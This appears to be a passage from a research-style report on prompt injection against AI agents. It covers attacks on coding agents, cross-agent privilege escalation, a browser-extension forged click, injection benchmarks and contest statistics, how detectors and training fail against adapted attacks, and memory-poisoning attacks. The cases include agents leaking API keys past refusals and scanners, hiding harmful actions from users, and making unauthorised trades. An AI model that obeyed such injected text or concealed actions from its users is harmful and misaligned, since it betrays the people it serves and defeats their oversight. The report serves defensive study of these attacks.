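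In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three such agents, found with the help of Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called it "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacker wrote instructions in the titles and comments that the agents normally read, and the agents exposed credentials through GitHub.

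| Agent | Where the attacker's text was | What the attack could obtain | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | API key, GitHub tokens and other secrets, posted as a comment or written to a log | Blocked one command | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | The agent's own API key, posted as a comment | Added warnings to the system prompt | $1,337 |
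| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | Secrets in the agent's working environment | Classed it as a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The attacker did not need a server to receive the data because the agents could post it to a page the attacker could read. Blocking connections to unknown sites would not stop this, since an agent that reviews code must be able to post comments. The attacks on Claude and Gemini started automatically. The Copilot attack worked only after someone on the project assigned Copilot the issue containing the instruction, which was hidden in the issue's normal view.

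Guan argues that Anthropic's and Google's fixes left the main problem in place, because Google did not change its agent's tools and Anthropic removed only one, leaving its agent with more than it needed. He reasonably predicts that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.

The companies also did little to warn users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated it critical and added a note to its documentation. GitHub at first said it could not reproduce the Copilot attack, then paid a bounty in March 2026. None of the companies had published an advisory or obtained a CVE number, which security scanners use to identify vulnerable software. The maintainers of a project using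 an old version might never have learned of the problem.

On April 29, Microsoft reported a related flaw in another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had anticipated that injected text might make the agent run commands, so commands ran in an isolated environment with the secrets removed. But the tool for reading files ran outside that environment. The researchers used an injected instruction to make the agent read its own API key with this tool and disclose it in a slightly altered form, which got past both the model's refusals to reveal keys and GitHub's scanner for leaked ones. On May 5, Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the files involved.

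The repair was quick and specific. The flaw arose because Anthropic had protected one tool well but overlooked another that could reach the same secret. Each tool a developer adds creates one more route to check.

Microsoft began this research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, somebody opened an issue that looked like a feature request and used it to get an agent to add hidden code to a project's documentation. If the project had accepted the change, the code could have stolen login data from visitors to its website. However, the repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. This is evidence that people outside research teams are trying such attacks, but not that any of the attacks has harmed a project's users.

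Researchers presented similar findings at a security conference in August. eSecurity Planet's article on the research, *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with possible results including stolen credentials and malicious changes to software that other people install. All three companies released mitigations, and this time one of the flaws, in Claude Code, received a CVE number.

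### From one agent to another

After Rehberger's reports in 2025, several vendors stopped their agents from changing their own settings without permission. But many developers use two or more coding agents on the same project, and in September 2025 Rehberger showed that one agent could still change another's settings. He called this cross-agent privilege escalation.

Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* gives an example in which injected text takes control of GitHub Copilot. Copilot then adds a malicious MCP server to the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code, which are stored in the same project. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's program. Copilot could also edit the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, and Claude Code could in turn loosen Copilot's settings.

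Here the attacker uses Copilot's ability to write files and Claude Code's ability to run programs. Claude Code doesn't have to read the original injected text, only a settings file that it has good reason to trust, so a filter that inspects only web pages and issues would not protect it.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might improve the protections later. As Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, observed, locking an agent's own settings stops helping once another agent can edit them. Rehberger recommends keeping each agent's configuration out of the others' reach and asking the user before any agent changes a hidden settings file. (Such changes can also outlast the session in which the attack happened, as in the memory persistence category.)

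Agents can also pass instructions to each other in their replies. Okta, a company that makes login software, describes a vulnerability from November 2025 called Agent Session Smuggling. One agent delegated part of its work to another, which hid an instruction to trade shares in an otherwise routine reply. The first agent made the trade without asking the user. The attack used the first agent's authority and resulted in an unauthorised trade rather than stolen data.

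If a hijacked agent can write where other agents will read, the injected text could spread. Rehberger noted that an attacker who controlled a developer's computer through Copilot could add the same instructions to the developer's other projects. Colleagues who downloaded those projects and used a vulnerable agent would then be exposed. Maloyan and Namiot call such attacks "viral", a term they also apply to attacks that spread through software packages and between cooperating agents.

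Researchers have produced this kind of spread in experiments. Microsoft Research cites two attack systems, Prompt Infection and ClawWorm, in which malicious prompts passed among cooperating agents without further help from the attacker. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, a chat service and the ability to run commands. The eleven cases it documents include one agent passing unsafe practices to another, agents obeying people other than their owners, and agents disclosing sensitive information.

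Microsoft Research also tested an internal platform of more than 100 agents, each of which acted for a person and communicated through forums and direct messages. It identified four risks that appeared only when agents interacted, and concluded that an individual agent's reliability does not predict how a network of agents will behave. A company that has tested each of its agents separately may therefore still be vulnerable. However, all these networks belonged to researchers, and it is much less certain how far an injection would spread among agents with different owners, models and permissions.

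### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

Some attacks use an agent's authority without any text written by the attacker. A July 2026 finding concerns Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages and act in a user's browser, including on sites where the user is logged in.

The problem began with an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts put there by other browser extensions. A malicious extension with no special permissions could therefore send Claude any prompt and make it act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub account. In response, Anthropic limited such outside requests in May to nine fixed tasks, with prompts it had written.

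Another company, Manifold Security, then found that a malicious extension could still start those tasks. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Claude for Chrome starts a task when the user clicks a certain button on claude.ai, but it did not check whether a person or a program had clicked it. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says that Anthropic's patch changed which requests could be made but did not change who could make them.

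In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran at once. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking". A malicious extension could use the forged click to start the task, but not to give Claude new instructions. Manifold did not demonstrate the theft of a user's mail.

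Manifold reported the problem on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying weakness under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 of the extension, released on July 7, and found the same code. No patch was available as of July 14.

The attack is not prompt injection under the definition used here, which requires attacker-written text that overrides someone's instructions. Anthropic wrote the prompt, and the model did what it was supposed to do with a prompt that seemed to come from its user. The attack worked the same way with three different Claude models because the error was in the extension's code. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection because the click causes the extension to load a prompt. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, likewise groups it with three other attacks on agents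 from the same month that she says share one flaw. ClaudeBleed counts as injection because it let the attacker write the prompt.

The two attacks need different fixes. Training a model to resist injected text would not help against a forged click, but Manifold says that adding one line of code to reject clicks produced by a program would stop it. Nobody has a one-line fix for the attack on ChatGPT's plugins, where the software correctly identified the source of the text and the model still followed the instructions in it.

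Both kinds of attack still involve a confused deputy, and the damage in both depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) describes another case involving Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop program. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features have the same design and also let a website direct an agent on someone's machine.

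## How often tool-using agents are hijacked, and what defences change

Attacks on ChatGPT's plugins, Copilot and Claude Code have shown that tool-using agents can be hijacked, but most were reported without a success rate. To estimate one, researchers have to repeat attacks under the same conditions, using either a fixed set of test cases or a contest.

### How the tests work

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The researchers add text to the file telling the agent to send money to someone else. The bank and its tools are simulated, so no real money moves. When the agent finishes, a program checks in the simulated accounts whether the attacker received a payment and whether the agent paid the bill. The test measures the attack success rate and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, which researchers call utility.

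*AgentDojo* (2024), the best-known test of this kind, has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases covering office software, banking, travel and Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo puts the injected text where outside material would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code checks whether the attack succeeded, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgement. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected goal directly, as a user request, to test whether the agent can carry it out. If it can't, a failed attack isn't evidence that the agent resists injection.

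*InjecAgent* (2024) came out three months earlier and was simpler. Its agents had two tools on average and took a single step, while AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 steps and about 20 tools. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report these counts in *AgentDyn* and argue that both tests are too easy on defences. An agent can plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks from the user's request alone, so a defence can score well by making the agent stick to its first plan. The outside material rarely contains useful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in, so a defence can also score well by ignoring every instruction in that material.

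The attacks are also dated. Li, Wen and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models on the most widely used attack wording. OpenAI has retired two of its own injection tests because recent models scored near the maximum on them. A near-zero success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a current model is safe.

### A contest with 271,588 attempts

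In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. The contest website hid the models' names from contestants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Its authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

Of the contest's 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools for purposes such as shopping or healthcare, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. Contestants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then give the user a reply that did not reveal it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and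 leave that message out of its summary. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment requirement because people usually read only an agent's final answer, and the record of its tool calls is often too long to check.

The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, followed Opus at 1.0% and 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had clearly lower rates than most of the others.

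More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

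Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-operating agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when it operated a computer, with 16.2% of attacks succeeding. Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable there, but only 1.1% succeeded.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical texts had succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who gets past a resistant model can therefore probably reuse the attack widely. The rerun attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

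These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with the same number of attempts. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. However, they could not send a second message after seeing how the agent reacted. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to hijack. Kimi K2, the only model tested with both settings, did somewhat better with reasoning on.

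### From one attempt to many

An attacker can send a hundred emails as easily as one. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A 1% success rate measured by trying each attack once can therefore make an agent seem much safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

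The formula assumes that p is the same for every task, which it usually isn't. Suppose an agent can't be hijacked in half of its tasks, and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of tasks, compared with the formula's 63%, and can never exceed 50%. In general, the more p varies between tasks around the same average, the further the true figure falls below the formula's.

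VentureBeat's report on screen tests of Claude Opus 4.6 shows the size of this effect. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent and had the same chance of success each time, the success rate would have reached 78.6% within ten attempts. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, and in about a fifth of cases all 200 failed.

The contest shows a similar gap. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that contestants would beat the model in about 80% of the scenarios. They beat it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%), although uneven effort across scenarios may explain part of the difference.

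Attempts can also depend on one another in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who sees the result of each attempt can improve the next one, which raises p. When OpenAI's researchers gave an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts, it succeeded more often if it could revise its text after each one than if it made the attempts separately. But if an attacker sends small variations of one text, a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that this can make a large collection of attacks misleading.

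Some companies now publish results for repeated attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Astra against 1,810 attacks saved from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's July figures for a Gray Swan test, also with 15 attempts, were 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so these figures don't establish that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

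On OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for Sol. TechRepublic reports that the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, and that these percentages do not measure the chance of a breach in a real product. Under the formula, even Astra's 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000, although the true figures would be lower if Astra is immune in some situations.

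### Attackers who adapt

Much of Astra's improvement comes from training against GPT-Red, the attacker described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Like the attacker in Guo and colleagues' training, GPT-Red tests and revises its text before submitting a final version. To attack an agent, it may change one tool output or a few unimportant files that the defending model will read. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final version works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task, so both improve together. GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow type of attack when it faced only one defender, so the researchers trained it against many.

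GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had when it was given the scenarios from the 2025 contest. The researchers also tried it on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

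The tests on GPT-5.6 show how much a fixed set of attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. None of the human attacks from the 2025 contest worked when the researchers reran them, though a grader had wrongly marked one as successful. The researchers then had GPT-Red write new attacks for the same scenarios, and just under 4% of attempts succeeded. On the strongest attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task, which had been kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from a little over 50% to 89%.

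Unlike most attackers, GPT-Red can query the model it is attacking and sometimes has access to the full record of what the model did. The tests also left out the safeguards that OpenAI's products add around the model. GPT-Red's success rates are therefore best read as a measure of the model's own weaknesses.

Published defences have the same problem with fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against injection or jailbreaking, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the cases, the contestants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

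### What defences cost and how they hold up

A defence can also fail by making the agent useless. Li, Wen and colleagues built a test, AgentDyn, to measure this. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, combined with injected goals to make 560 cases. The tasks average seven steps, and in each one the agent must change its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside material.

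The table combines results from AgentDyn with those of Nasr and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are for GPT-4o on AgentDyn, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model. The last column shows how a defence holds up against a determined attacker, but its figures can't be compared directly with the others because they come from different tests and mostly different models.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adapted attacks |
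|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | – |
| Prompt Sandwiching (marking) | 63% | 31% | over 95% |
| Spotlighting (marking) | 55% | 28% | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 55% | 9% | 96% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 60% | 27% | over 90% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10% | 2% | 71% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 0% | 1% | over 90% |
| Tool Filter (restricted design) | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Progent (restricted design) | 7% | 2% | not tested |
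| DRIFT (restricted design) | 30% | 1% | not tested |
| CaMeL (restricted design) | 0% | 0% | not tested |

**Marking untrusted text** is the simplest defence. Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each output. Neither made GPT-4o less useful, but neither stopped most of the attacks. Markers work only if the model follows them, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that an attacker's writing style can influence the model more than the markers do.

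**Training** changes the model itself, for example by teaching it to rank instructions by source. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore instructions in outside data, had the best balance of utility and security on AgentDyn. But on AgentDojo, standard attacks against it succeeded about 2% of the time, and adapted ones 96%. Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks, which does not prepare a model for new ones. Adding more attacks of the same kind may not help, since Zorz reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

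Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on image recognition that developers should generate new attacks during training, aimed at the model as it improves. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red. On one difficult class of direct attacks, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained without such an attacker, to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models. This training can make successful attacks rare, but it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Astra's later results are much better, but they measure success rates only for the attacks that OpenAI and Gray Swan tried.

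**Detectors** scan outside text for injections before the agent acts on it. On AgentDyn, ProtectAI's detector mistook so many helpful instructions for attacks that GPT-4o completed no tasks. PromptGuard did little harm when there was no attack, but during attacks the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 21%. This happened because the software throws away the whole tool output, including the information the agent needs, when PromptGuard finds an injection.

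Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, and adapted attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to injected text. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which were most of the attacks Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

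### Asking the user

Many agents ask for approval before they send a message or spend money. This helps only if someone is there to respond and sees what the agent is about to do. In Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, the user did not see this. On AgentDyn, agents stopped to ask for confirmation so often that Li, Wen and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. Their results therefore don't measure how much confirmation would have helped.

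OpenAI tested a written policy on when its agents should ask, using realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The test counted harmful mistakes such as unauthorised purchases, whether or not anyone had attacked the agent. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of these mistakes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was already lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

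A policy that tells an agent to ask the user for confirmation is part of the prompt, so it works only while the model follows it. An agent that has accepted an attacker's instruction might not ask. Confirmation protects better when ordinary code requires it for every use of a tool, as in the change Zapier made to its ChatGPT plugin. But this interrupts users often, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading.

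### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

The remaining defences are meant to limit the damage if injected text fools a model. A common one is to run the agent in an isolated environment with access to only a few services. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent can send mail, an injected instruction can still make it put private data in a plausible email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead checks each tool call and where its data came from. It uses two models, a design known as Dual LLM.

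Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send the quarterly report to the address in Priya's latest email. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds Priya's latest email, extracts an address, opens the report and sends it to that address.
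2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and records where the text came from.
3. Someone or something has to read the email to find the address, so the interpreter passes it to a second model that cannot call tools. This model returns an address, which the interpreter labels as coming from the email.
4. Before sending the report, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy that a developer wrote in advance. The policy might allow reports to go only to company addresses or to addresses the employee typed. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

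If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, the second model may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and no line of the program opens that file. The injected text therefore cannot add an action to the plan. The attacker can still try to make the second model return the wrong address, and the company then depends on its policy to catch the error. CaMeL also cannot verify the email's contents, so a false statement could still end up in a summary.

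On AgentDojo, CaMeL provided much better security than marking or filtering tools, with a fairly modest loss of utility, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any model. Li, Wen and colleagues explain that CaMeL writes its program before seeing any outside material, so it can't adjust when a website requires a login code or a file is somewhere else. Every AgentDyn task requires such an adjustment, which makes the test a worst case for CaMeL. The zero success rate for attacks is also not very informative, because an agent that completes no tasks is hard to misuse.

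Someone also has to write CaMeL's policies. *AutoDojo* (2026) did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL either. Rewording an injection should not break CaMeL's main guarantee, which does not depend on a model recognising the injection. An attacker would have to look for a policy that allows too much or an error in the interpreter.

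Less rigid designs fall between CaMeL and an unprotected agent. Tool Filter chooses at the start which tools a task will need, and on AgentDyn it often removed necessary ones. Progent adjusts permissions as the agent works, but it blocked more and more useful tools during long tasks. DRIFT also makes a plan in advance, but a separate component can approve departures from it. DRIFT kept the fixed attack's success rate at about 1% and let GPT-4o complete 30% of the tasks, compared with 53% without a defence.

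How much a restrictive design limits an agent's usefulness therefore depends on the job. An agent that pays invoices by the same steps every month could use a fixed plan and lose little. A general assistant that has to navigate unfamiliar websites would become much less useful, so its developers have to rely more on training and confirmation, neither of which guarantees that an attack will fail.

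## Memory persistence

Designs such as CaMeL limit what untrusted text can do during a task. But if an agent saves some of that text to its memory, the text can return in a later task as an established fact about the user.

### How assistants remember

Conversations do not change a language model, so an assistant's memory of its users is text that its software saves and adds to the context of later sessions.

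Some of this text consists of individual facts that ChatGPT saves with a tool. According to Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, Rehberger got the model to reveal in May 2025 that these facts appeared in its system prompt as a dated list, with entries such as the city where the user lived.

Memory can also include summaries of past sessions. Rehberger found that ChatGPT had built a profile of him, covering his work and how he liked answers formatted, and kept the messages he had typed in about 40 recent conversations. Users could not inspect this profile at the time. Willison had to restart an experiment when he realised that ChatGPT had his location from earlier chats. OpenAI now offers a summary that users can read and correct, but *Memory in ChatGPT* says it may leave things out. The same document lists connected apps, such as Gmail, among the sources memory can use.

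Coding agents often keep their memory in files. Claude Code writes notes about the user and the project in files called MEMORY.md and reads them in later sessions. Projects can also contain settings files for the agent. According to Check Point Research, anyone allowed to change a shared project can edit its Claude Code settings, and developers who copy the project get those settings automatically.

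Damianakis and Psounis compiled a ranking in which automatically saved memory has no authority. But ChatGPT put saved facts in the system prompt, and Claude Code did the same with its memory files until a security report in 2026. This placement could lead a model trained to trust its system prompt to trust a planted memory too.

### From one session to the next

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a stored injection into four stages. Suppose a stranger sends the employee an email that instructs the office assistant to remember that the employee prefers a certain travel agency.

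1. **Injection.** The assistant reads the email.
2. **Persistence.** It saves the false preference.
3. **Incorporation.** A week later, the employee asks for help with a trip, and the software loads the preference into the context.
4. **Activation.** The assistant recommends the agency.

Xie and colleagues write the context at step t of session s as

C_{s,t} = A( I, H_{s,t}, p_{s,t}, q_{s,t} )

where I is the developer's instructions, H is the history of the current session, p is whatever the software has loaded from storage, q is the current input, and A is the process that combines them. The stranger's email was part of H in the first session, and H does not carry over to the next one. Only the saved preference returns, as part of p, perhaps in the assistant's own words. The later session therefore contains an honest request and a plausible note about the employee, with no trace of the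 attacker. To find the cause, someone would have to connect the note to an email the assistant read a week earlier.

The researchers compare this to stored cross-site scripting, an attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing code, the site saves it, and later visitors' browsers run it because it comes from a site they trust. In both attacks, the harm can come long after the attacker has left.

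The website attack is more reliable because a browser runs the code whenever it loads the page, while a model may ignore a planted memory. It is also easier to prevent, because web developers can make browsers display comments as plain text, but an assistant's memory is useful only if it influences the assistant's answers.

### ChatGPT's memory as spyware

Rehberger demonstrated all four stages in 2024 on ChatGPT's Mac app, as described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The victim used ChatGPT to open an untrusted web page, and text on the page made ChatGPT save a new memory. This memory told ChatGPT to load an image, which could be invisible, from the attacker's server and put the conversation in the image's web address. Every new chat loaded the memory, so the attacker continued to receive the victim's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

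OpenAI already knew about both weaknesses. Rehberger had reported the leak through images in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on outside addresses, but the check protected only the web version. In May 2024, he reported that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June, he sent a demonstration combining the two. His injected text stopped working in July, but he found another version that worked.

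OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September 2024. The fix did not stop web pages from planting memories, which Rehberger said was still possible in May 2025. An attacker could no longer use this method to copy every conversation but could still give ChatGPT false information about its user.

### Claude Code's memory files

Cisco demonstrated an attack that reached Claude Code's memory through a software package. A user asked the agent to set up a project, and the agent offered to install the required packages. Installing a package can run a program written by the package's author. Once the user approved the installation, the attacker's program overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the context before each prompt. If the user had turned off automatic memory, the program turned it back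 on.

The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt. Cisco's researchers first planted an instruction to start every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude did so each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key. Claude recommended putting it in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the project could read it, and gave no warning.

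Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any program running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

Anthropic has a point, because a malicious program with this much access could also steal the developer's passwords directly. The case is therefore weak evidence of what injected text can do by itself. But the planted memory would keep producing bad advice in other projects, even after a restart. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler explains how one poisoned memory could spread to other users and to subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the researchers, calls Anthropic's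 change the right fix for this route but asks how many other tools trust stored text in the same way.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of memory injection outside research comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to influence assistants' memories. These buttons open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompts requested a summary, but also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

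Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found at least 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft attributes the rapid spread to free, ready-made tools that add such buttons to a website.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the text. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

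A biased recommendation is usually less serious than a stolen conversation, but it can matter a lot when someone asks about an investment or a medical treatment. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust strangers' comments on it.

Although these prompts arrive in the user's message, they count as indirect injection because the company wrote them.

### How often stored injections work

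Xie and colleagues measured the stages separately. They describe each attack by where the text comes from, where it persists, how it returns to the agent's context and what it is meant to change. Text can persist in the agent's memory, in files, or in data held by a connected tool or application. The software may load it automatically, or the agent may have to search for it, open a file or call a tool.

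The researchers built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and ran them on an agent with 14 tools. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save data. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the stored data and started a new session with an ordinary request from the victim. They ran each case three times.

The overall success rate is the product of three rates: how often the agent saved the text, how often the saved text returned to the context, and how often the returned text had the intended effect. The table averages the results for the three subject areas.

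| Model | Saved | Loaded, if saved | Took effect, if loaded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 89% | 79% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48% | 96% | 89% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 72% | 25% | 17% |

On average, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. GLM-5.1 saved the injected text less than half the time but usually acted on it once it was loaded, whereas the much smaller Llama model saved most of it but seldom acted on it. Text stored where the software loads it automatically always returned to the context, compared with about half of the text the agent had to search for.

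The attacker's goal mattered even more. Attacks succeeded in 73.6% of attempts to plant a false fact and 35.5% of attempts to change the agent's actions, but only 6.8% of attempts to change its preferences. When loaded text had no effect, the most common reason was that the agent kept to its existing criteria for making a choice. Some of the promotional prompts Microsoft found may therefore do little, although a claim that a company is a trusted source is closer to a false fact than to a preference.

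The attacker's text reached the agent as a request, so the test is weaker evidence of how often an agent would save an instruction it read in an email or on a web page.

### A single email to a personal agent

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in July in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Their attacker could send the victim one email and never saw the result. The targets were personal agents such as OpenClaw, open-source software that can read its user's mail, run tasks in the background and keep notes in files. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved a false memory, did not reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

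The emails came from an automated attacker called MemGhost. When agents checked mail in the background, it succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked the agent to check the mail, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either agent.

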